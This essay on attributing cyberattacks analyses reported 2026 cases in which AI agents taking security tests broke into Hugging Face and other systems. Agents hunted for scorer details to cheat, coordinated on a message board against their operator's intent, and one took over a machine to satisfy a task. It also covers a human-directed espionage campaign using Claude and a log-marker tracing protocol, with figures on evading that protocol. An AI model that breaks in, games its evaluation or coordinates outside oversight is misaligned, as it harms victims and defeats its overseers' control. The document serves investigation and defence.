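The attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of inferring motive from behaviour, because the company and outside investigators each published an account of the motive, and the investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the test, describes 898 tasks based on real security flaws. In each task, the agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to develop it into a working attack. To prove it has succeeded, the agent submits a "flag", a piece of text that it should be able to get only by breaking into the target.

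Hugging Face's best evidence that the agents wanted the answers to their test was the data they had looked at. According to the passage Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, another cybersecurity test. A criminal with the same access would probably have taken much more.

However, Hugging Face released this account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on 28 July (Willison, 2026), by which time it already knew the task from OpenAI. Nobody can now tell whether it could have guessed the task from the five datasets alone.

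Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, the program that would mark their answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

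The agents had good reason to care more about the scorer than about the solutions. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, and many were already confident of this, so they did not expect to find a legitimate solution to steal. They had also worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they held back because they believed, based on the paper about the test, that the scorer would reject any flag not obtained through the assigned flaw. They hoped that records of other attempts, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer decided.

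The belief was false. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, without breaking into Hugging Face. An analyst using inverse planning would have struggled to discover this from outside, because she would have been working out what a sensible agent would do given its beliefs and would have had no reason to suspect this mistake.

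The agents' motives were also mixed. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
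| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of them, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues say the two were often hard to tell apart, and they did not have time to check the labels carefully. The agents that joined in one hour may also differ from the rest of the roughly 700 attackers. The scorer is probably the better answer, but we can't be sure from these numbers.

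OpenAI had access to the same kind of records, but its technical report describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two accounts came out at about the same time, and OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation. So even people who can read an attacker's reasoning may summarise its motive differently.

Hugging Face's answer was still close. An agent would have searched for datasets connected with the test whether it wanted the solutions or wanted to understand the scorer, so analysts could not tell from the datasets which aim mattered more. The forecaster and the second spy in the port example are tied in the same way. Not knowing which aim mattered more would have made little difference to attribution, because both aims point to someone who was running the test.

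Neither aim is among the usual motives of money, ideology, espionage and entertainment, but both are easy to understand once analysts know what the agents had been told to do.

### Asking about the task

An analyst could therefore ask what assigned task would make the attack a sensible step, instead of asking who benefits. Bostrom suggested something similar when he listed design, along with instrumental convergence, as a way to predict an advanced AI system's behaviour. If designers succeed in giving a system a goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal.

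An episode from May 2026 shows why the question can be useful. An OpenAI agent in training couldn't find a protein database file it needed. According to OpenAI, the agent guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched the site using somebody's access token, which was already exposed on the internet. An investigator who asked who would benefit might have suspected a rival laboratory or a state interested in biology, while one who asked about the task could have started with the more ordinary explanation that somebody had given an agent an exercise with a missing file.

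In the July attack, asking the question would have pointed to a useful kind of suspect. An agent taking the ExploitGym and CyberGym tests would have had a reason to steal data about them, and the organisations that give such tests are mostly AI developers and evaluators. Hugging Face could have asked them to check their records. Asking the question could also have misled Hugging Face, because the maintainers of ExploitGym were obvious suspects but had no part in running the test. A person who wanted to publish a dishonestly high score would also have had a reason to take the same files.

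Considering an AI system's goals can help analysts explain why it leaves a system it has broken into. During Anthropic's tests, an unreleased model got into a stranger's cloud account. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), it stopped when it realised that the account had "no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge", its assigned exercise. A thief would have had no reason to leave. But this is only weak evidence about how agents behave, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points.

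### When the task question fails

The main difficulty is that a victim rarely knows the AI agent's task, and people give agents a huge variety of tasks. An imaginative analyst could invent a task to explain any set of logs, but that explanation would be no better than saying a demon fixed the coin tosses. She needs some idea of which tasks are common and what agents do when they get stuck. Even then, she could not work out some explanations, such as the shared company name in Anthropic's test.

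Analysts should also consider tasks that are impossible or that the agent has misunderstood, because the strangest behaviour may come from agents whose task leaves them nothing sensible to do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they used during the attack. In another episode in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to break through the service that supplied its software.

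Working from goals is less useful when agents act in groups. About 1,200 agents used the message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. A quarter of those in the sample joined the attack at least partly because another agent had given them work or because they were dividing work among themselves. Their own tasks did not explain what they did. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that received them often passed parts on to others. It was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's computers and the programs that the agents had to attack, so it had others map the routes out of the company's network. They found no connection, and it seemed to stop looking. An investigator who saw only the mapping might have taken it for preparation for a larger attack.

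Some agents even acted against their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that ran experiments likely to end their runs, so that the others could learn from the results. One gave up a very large remaining budget after others urged it to, reasoning that its own chance of success was already close to zero. These cases count against expecting every AI system to protect itself. They are consistent with Bostrom's thesis, because survival matters to such an agent only as a means to something else.

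When the attacker is a group, the analyst could ask what shared aim would make sense of its actions. In this case, most of the agents shared the aim of getting marks for tasks they could not complete. But the victim would first have to recognise the attackers as a group whose members had different tasks. It could easily mistake their varied interests for a single attacker with a complicated plan, or for several unrelated attackers.

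An agent's goals may also drift away from its task. The 66 agents that showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials, and the 44 that were exploring, had strayed somewhat from the flaws they were supposed to exploit. The investigators paraphrased one agent as reasoning that "generic capabilities could be useful for my peer community". This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, although the agents still seem to have wanted these capabilities to pass the test.

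Training can encourage such drift. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time directly. The training system rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. When a model trained like this breaks into something, its current task explains only part of what it does. The rest comes from habits that were rewarded in earlier tasks, which an outside investigator cannot see.

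None of the 2026 agents is known to have abandoned its task for a goal of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and Axios drew the same conclusion about both companies' models. If an agent did develop such a goal, investigators could still use the task question to identify the organisation that ran it, as long as enough of the agent's behaviour reflected the original task. But the organisation could then truthfully say that nothing in the task called for a break-in, and investigators might conclude that they had the wrong suspect.

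## How should investigators change their method without blaming AI too readily?

An organisation that ordered a break-in could falsely claim that nothing in its agent's task called for one. Investigators who have learned to suspect AI systems might believe the claim and let the people responsible escape blame. A better method has to avoid both this error and the one the port's analyst made.

### An attack that people directed and an AI mostly carried out

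In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

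Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A human operator then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. At its busiest, Claude made several requests per second, far more than people could.

People chose GTG-1002's targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They also wrote the software that coordinated Claude's work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, calls building this software the hardest part of the operation. GTG-1002 was therefore a human attacker with an AI tool, and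 motive could still point to the right people. An analyst who saw only the speed of the attack in a victim's logs might have missed this and decided that no person was in charge.

### The evidence against China

Anthropic did not explain in its report why it thought the group was Chinese. Klein gave CyberScoop some reasons within days. In December his colleague Logan Graham gave Congress a similar list, which is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Between them, they offered three kinds of evidence:

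- The group reached Claude through a sophisticated network that hid its location. Klein said its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers.
- Its targets matched known Chinese targets and, according to Klein, the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
- Its operators kept Chinese office hours, stopped for lunch, and took weekends and Chinese national holidays off.

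Klein added that he could not disclose everything. The infrastructure may be the strongest of this evidence, but Anthropic published none of it. Inferring the attacker from the choice of targets is an argument from motive. Beijing shares a time zone with Singapore and Perth, so the office hours fit all three. The holidays narrow this down somewhat, although a careful impostor could observe them too. The lunch breaks are probably better evidence that people were in charge than that they were Chinese.

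Politicians cited the high-confidence attribution before they had these details. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), three committee leaders did so in letters sent three weeks before Graham testified. The entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, uses the more cautious wording "likely China nexus".

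Many critics complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their logs. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who objected that outsiders could verify little of the report. The article contrasts Anthropic with the security firm Volexity, which had published such indicators a month earlier when it described another group of hackers using AI. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Sharing them privately helps those partners defend themselves, but it leaves everyone else unable to check the accusation.

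Observers also drew different conclusions from the group's choice of Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. She suggested they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic at all if China was doing so well in AI. Graham's more mundane explanation was that Claude is good at coding.

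Anthropic may well be right about China, but the public evidence is too thin to settle the question. The company had much better evidence that people directed the campaign, because it could see their instructions and approvals in its own records.

### Who would say "our AI did it"?

China's embassy in Washington rejected all responsibility and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. China did not blame an AI system. A flat denial is simpler than blaming an AI as long as nobody can prove where an attack came from, but blaming an AI becomes more attractive once somebody can prove it.

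Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that a commander may authorise an autonomous cyber weapon long before it attacks, and can then disclaim knowledge of what it did. This excuse would help a state little under international law, because the actions of its own organs, such as a military cyber command, count as the state's actions whoever or whatever carried them out. It would help more if a private contractor had run the system, since accusers would have to show that the state effectively controlled that particular operation.

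The commander has more to gain than the government from blaming the AI system. To convict a commander of failing to prevent crimes, a court generally has to establish what the commander knew or should have known, and an AI system may act too fast to give any warning. The government could also benefit politically, because other countries would probably respond less harshly to an accident than to an attack it had ordered.

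A company that blames an intrusion on its own AI agent is still admitting that its agent did it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) warned in July that companies could face legal exposure for intrusions by their own agents that nobody had authorised. Still, a company would probably face lighter consequences for an accident than for a deliberate crime.

Several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, said in 2026 that their AI systems had broken into or attacked real targets without orders. Nobody has shown that any of these claims was false, and outside investigators read many of OpenAI's transcripts. There seems to be no publicly known case of a state or company ordering an attack and then blaming its AI. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful lie of this kind would look like an ordinary accident.

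The claim could also be partly true. An article in Just Security discusses agents that a government uses for cyber operations and then loses control of. If a government told an agent to attack one network and the agent attacked another, the government could honestly say it had not ordered the second attack, but the victim would have good reason not to believe it.

An attacker who plans to blame the AI could prepare that excuse in advance by giving the agent an innocent-looking task. GTG-1002's operators did something similar for a different purpose when they told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the campaign looked to Anthropic like thousands of small, plausible security tasks. Investigators should therefore not accept an agent's written instructions as proof of what its operator wanted.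 They also need to know whether anyone approved the agent's later steps and what happened to the stolen data.

### Put an AI system on the list from the start

The simplest change is to put an AI system acting without orders on every list of suspects. This takes little effort and prevents the mistake in the radar example, where the analyst gave such a system a prior of zero without deciding to. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026, describe a growing number of AI systems that interact at machine speed, often with limited human oversight, so the possibility is no longer far-fetched.

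One objection to blaming AI is that it can seem to explain almost anything. GTG-1002 shows how an analyst could mistake signs of AI for signs that nobody was in charge. Volexity, for example, inferred that the hackers it studied were using AI because of their nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of their campaigns. That is reasonable evidence that an AI did some of the work, but people were still running the campaigns.

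Analysts can avoid blaming AI too readily by asking separately whether an AI carried out the attack and whether a person ordered it. As more spies and criminals use AI agents, an attack's speed will become less useful for answering the second question.

### Read the logs before the politics

Analysts could also assess the technical and behavioural evidence before considering motive, because having a suspect in mind can affect how they interpret ambiguous evidence. At the port, a colleague who knew nothing about the dispute might have thought of other reasons for the search for "defence".

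Investigators can first give the logs to someone who does not know the victim's name or the political situation. That person writes down what the intruder did and how likely each type of attacker would be to do it. The team discusses who benefits only after this is done.

This is hard because file names often reveal the victim and a small organisation may have only one analyst. In an emergency, the political context may also help a government guess which systems an attacker will target next. Technical evidence can mislead too. Researchers doubted the forged header at the Winter Olympics, which pointed to North Korea, partly because North Korea had no apparent motive. Analysts should therefore still consider motive, but later in the analysis.

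### Treat a missing motive as evidence, but weak evidence

If nobody on the list had a reason to attack, the list may be incomplete, and analysts could look for other suspects. The investigators in The Dalles instead took the lack of a motive as a reason to doubt that there was an attack.

A missing motive is weaker evidence of AI involvement if human attackers also often seem to lack one. Suppose that investigators can see no motive in 20 per cent of intrusions that people ordered, perhaps because the attackers picked vulnerable victims at random, and in 80 per cent of those that nobody ordered. If the initial probability that an undirected AI system was responsible is 2 per cent, the missing motive raises it only to about 7.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an analyst should not conclude from a missing motive alone that an AI system was responsible.

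It is also hard to tell when a motive is missing. Saade noticed something that did not fit an ordinary espionage campaign and proposed a subtler motive that explained it. That explanation may be right, but an analyst who can always think of a subtler motive will never conclude that a motive is missing. It would help to list each suspect's possible motives before looking at the details that seem odd.

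### Allow "unknown, possibly no human director" as a finding

An investigation can also end without naming anyone. Malik and colleagues divide attribution into three levels: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. An answer at one level does not settle the others. When they apply this framework to past attacks, they record some answers as "undocumented" or "unresolvable". They consider it established, for example, that the NotPetya system was Russia's, but find no public record of who authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine.

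A similar form would let an analyst report what she knows about the system without guessing who gave the order. If the official options include "unknown, possibly no human director", she is also under less pressure to name the suspect with the best motive.

Investigators could settle too easily on a finding of "possibly no human director". A minister who does not want a confrontation could use it to avoid accusing a guilty state, and attackers who knew this would try to make their operations look undirected. The finding should therefore include the records investigators searched, the evidence that would change their minds and a date for reviewing the case. It should also require some positive evidence, such as behaviour that makes sense only as part of an unrelated task. Without such evidence, the analyst should write only "unknown".

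### Ask the companies that keep the logs

Investigators could ask AI developers and computing providers to search their records early, even if they have no reason to suspect an AI system. Such searches uncovered most of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic also discovered GTG-1002 through its own monitoring, within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. Graham told Congress that Anthropic already had agreements with other AI developers to share threat information.

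A vague request would often fail, though. To search for "somebody breaking into a port", a developer would have to read an enormous number of customer sessions, which would be slow and intrusive. It might still miss the attack, because each step could look like legitimate security work, as it did with GTG-1002. A developer may also be reluctant to look hard for evidence that its own model caused the damage. Investigators need to ask for something specific and have a way to check that the developer has looked.

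### Tracing an agent to its account

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make the request specific. It works when the agent uses a model that a vendor, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs on its own computers. The victim can see the attack and the vendor can see the account behind it, but neither can link the two alone. An authority acting for the victim, such as the police, therefore plants a marker where the agent will read it. The agent sends what it reads to the model, so the marker ends up in the vendor's logs.

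1. **Plant the marker.** If the agent answers messages, the authority can send it one. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next, leave the marker there and set an alarm that goes off when the agent reads it.
2. **Send the request.** The authority notes the time τ at which the agent read the marker. It asks each participating vendor to search from τ − δ to τ + δ, where δ allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
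3. **Search the logs.** Each vendor looks for the marker in the sessions that were active during that period, without showing the authority anyone else's data.
4. **Act on the result.** The vendor ranks the sessions that match. It can warn or suspend the account's owner, or give the details to the authority through a legal process.

The simplest marker is an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference code. Chocron and colleagues report recovering every code they put into a conversation or planted in a practice server's responses. Web pages were less reliable, because an agent's software may summarise or strip a page before passing it to the model. Codes in file names and visible text got through more often than hidden ones.

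Somebody who wants to avoid detection can rewrite everything before the model reads it, which would destroy an exact code. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use markers that depend on meaning, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. The authority secretly picks k properties from a longer list and works them into the text. The vendor reports a match if it finds at least m of them. The researchers tested this with k = 5 in three settings:

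| Setting | m | Found with no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible properties and alters each one it finds. In conversations, this hid most of the markers. But it should also remove information the agent needs, because an operator who cannot tell which five properties the authority chose has to remove many to be safe. If there are 30 possible properties and a match requires three of the five, an operator who completely removes 15 will escape half the time. To be certain of escaping, it would have to remove 28.

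Even a false-match rate of 3.6 per cent would produce about 360 wrong matches if 10,000 sessions were active during the search period. A stricter setting, which required the vendor to find six of the seven properties on a web page, cut the rate to 0.23 per cent, or 23 in 10,000, but the vendor then found only 76.7 per cent of the marked pages. A match gives investigators a lead to follow, but it is not enough to accuse anyone. The cyberattack results are the least certain because they come from one small model attempting 15 practice challenges, with only 150 unmarked sessions for comparison.

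An exact code may be enough to trace an AI system acting without orders, because its operator has no reason to filter out markers. The system also can't easily avoid leaving a trace by recognising the code, because the vendor has already logged the code by then.

The protocol cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers, because no vendor has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from the start. The protocol would also fail if somebody stole a model and ran it privately. If somebody stole an account instead, the search would succeed but lead to the account's rightful owner, who is another victim.

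The method also requires the agent to come back. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was active there for about an hour and nobody noticed, so nobody could have planted anything. Most of the 2026 agents were running in developers' own tests, so a search of customer accounts might have missed them. A wider search would have required the developer to look for evidence against itself, and Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor searches honestly.

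They think existing methods are good enough for individual incidents but too slow if agents start to cause very large numbers of them, so they don't claim that investigators need the protocol for every case.

### An investigation at a river authority

In this invented incident, a river authority discovers that somebody broke into its network five nights in a row and copied reservoir readings and dam inspection reports. The country upstream is building a dam that the authority's government opposes, and talks about the dam begin in three weeks. Nobody has demanded money. An investigator who considered only motive would suspect the upstream country.

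The authority's analyst starts with a list of four suspects: the neighbour's intelligence service, a criminal group, an AI system acting without orders, and somebody else. She notes that the neighbour or the criminals could be using an AI agent as a tool.

She then removes the names from the logs and sends them to a colleague at the national cyber agency who has not heard about the break-in. He finds several requests per second and dozens of failed logins with tiny variations. He concludes that an AI agent probably did the work, which rules out none of the suspects. The activity also stopped four times, for about ten minutes each, just before the intruder used a new password or copied files out. This looks like an agent waiting for a person's approval, as Claude did for GTG-1002. But a usage limit on the agent's model might also cause pauses, so he counts them only as moderate evidence that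 somebody was in charge.

The intruder opens the same folder every night, so the cyber agency leaves a file there containing a made-up reference code. The intruder reads the file at 2.14 am. The agency asks AI companies to search their sessions from 2.09 to 2.19, and one company finds the code in a single session. The account belongs to a small firm that makes irrigation software, and the agent's instructions are to collect reservoir data for a drought forecast.

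The instructions could be a cover story and the account could be stolen, even though an AI system acting without orders now looks like the obvious answer. The software firm has no record of any such forecast. According to the AI company's records, the firm's access key had always connected from its own office until two weeks earlier, when it began connecting from rented servers. A short reply approving the next step also follows each of the four pauses in the session. Somebody had stolen the key and was directing the agent.

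The analyst considers motive only after this. The thief had used the same key against a chain of dental clinics, a law firm and a furniture importer. In every case, including the river authority's, the thief had told the agent to look for insurance policies and annual accounts. Extortionists would want these to work out how much a victim could pay. The neighbour would like the dam reports, but it has no obvious use for a dentist's insurance policy. A careful state could have attacked the other victims as a disguise, so the analyst reports that the culprits are probably criminals and that she does not know their names. She adds that only motive connects the neighbour to the break-in.

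Other evidence could have led her to a different suspect:

| Evidence | A state | A criminal group | An AI system acting without orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine speed | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Replies approving major steps | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Other victims | Share a political or military interest | Can pay, or have data to sell | Relate to one task, or were easy to enter |
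| The account | Stolen, or part of a hidden network | Stolen, or hard to trace | An ordinary customer's, or the developer's own |
| Instructions to the agent | Name the target, perhaps with a cover story | Name the target, perhaps with a cover story | Do not ask for a break-in |
| The stolen data | Somebody studies it | Somebody sells it or demands a ransom | It goes into the agent's work, or nobody uses it |

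No single row is enough, since a state can steal data that it never reads and a criminal can use an ordinary account. But if the software firm had had a record of the forecast, its key had never left the office, nobody had replied during the pauses, and the readings had ended up in the forecast, the analyst could have concluded with some confidence that nobody had ordered the break-in. She would still have checked whether anyone at the firm had sent the dam reports elsewhere.

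If no AI company had found the code, she could not have ruled out an AI agent, because the intruder might have been running its own model. She would have had only the pauses and the neighbour's motive to go on. She would have recorded her finding as "unknown", noted that the pauses suggest a human director, and set a date to review the case.
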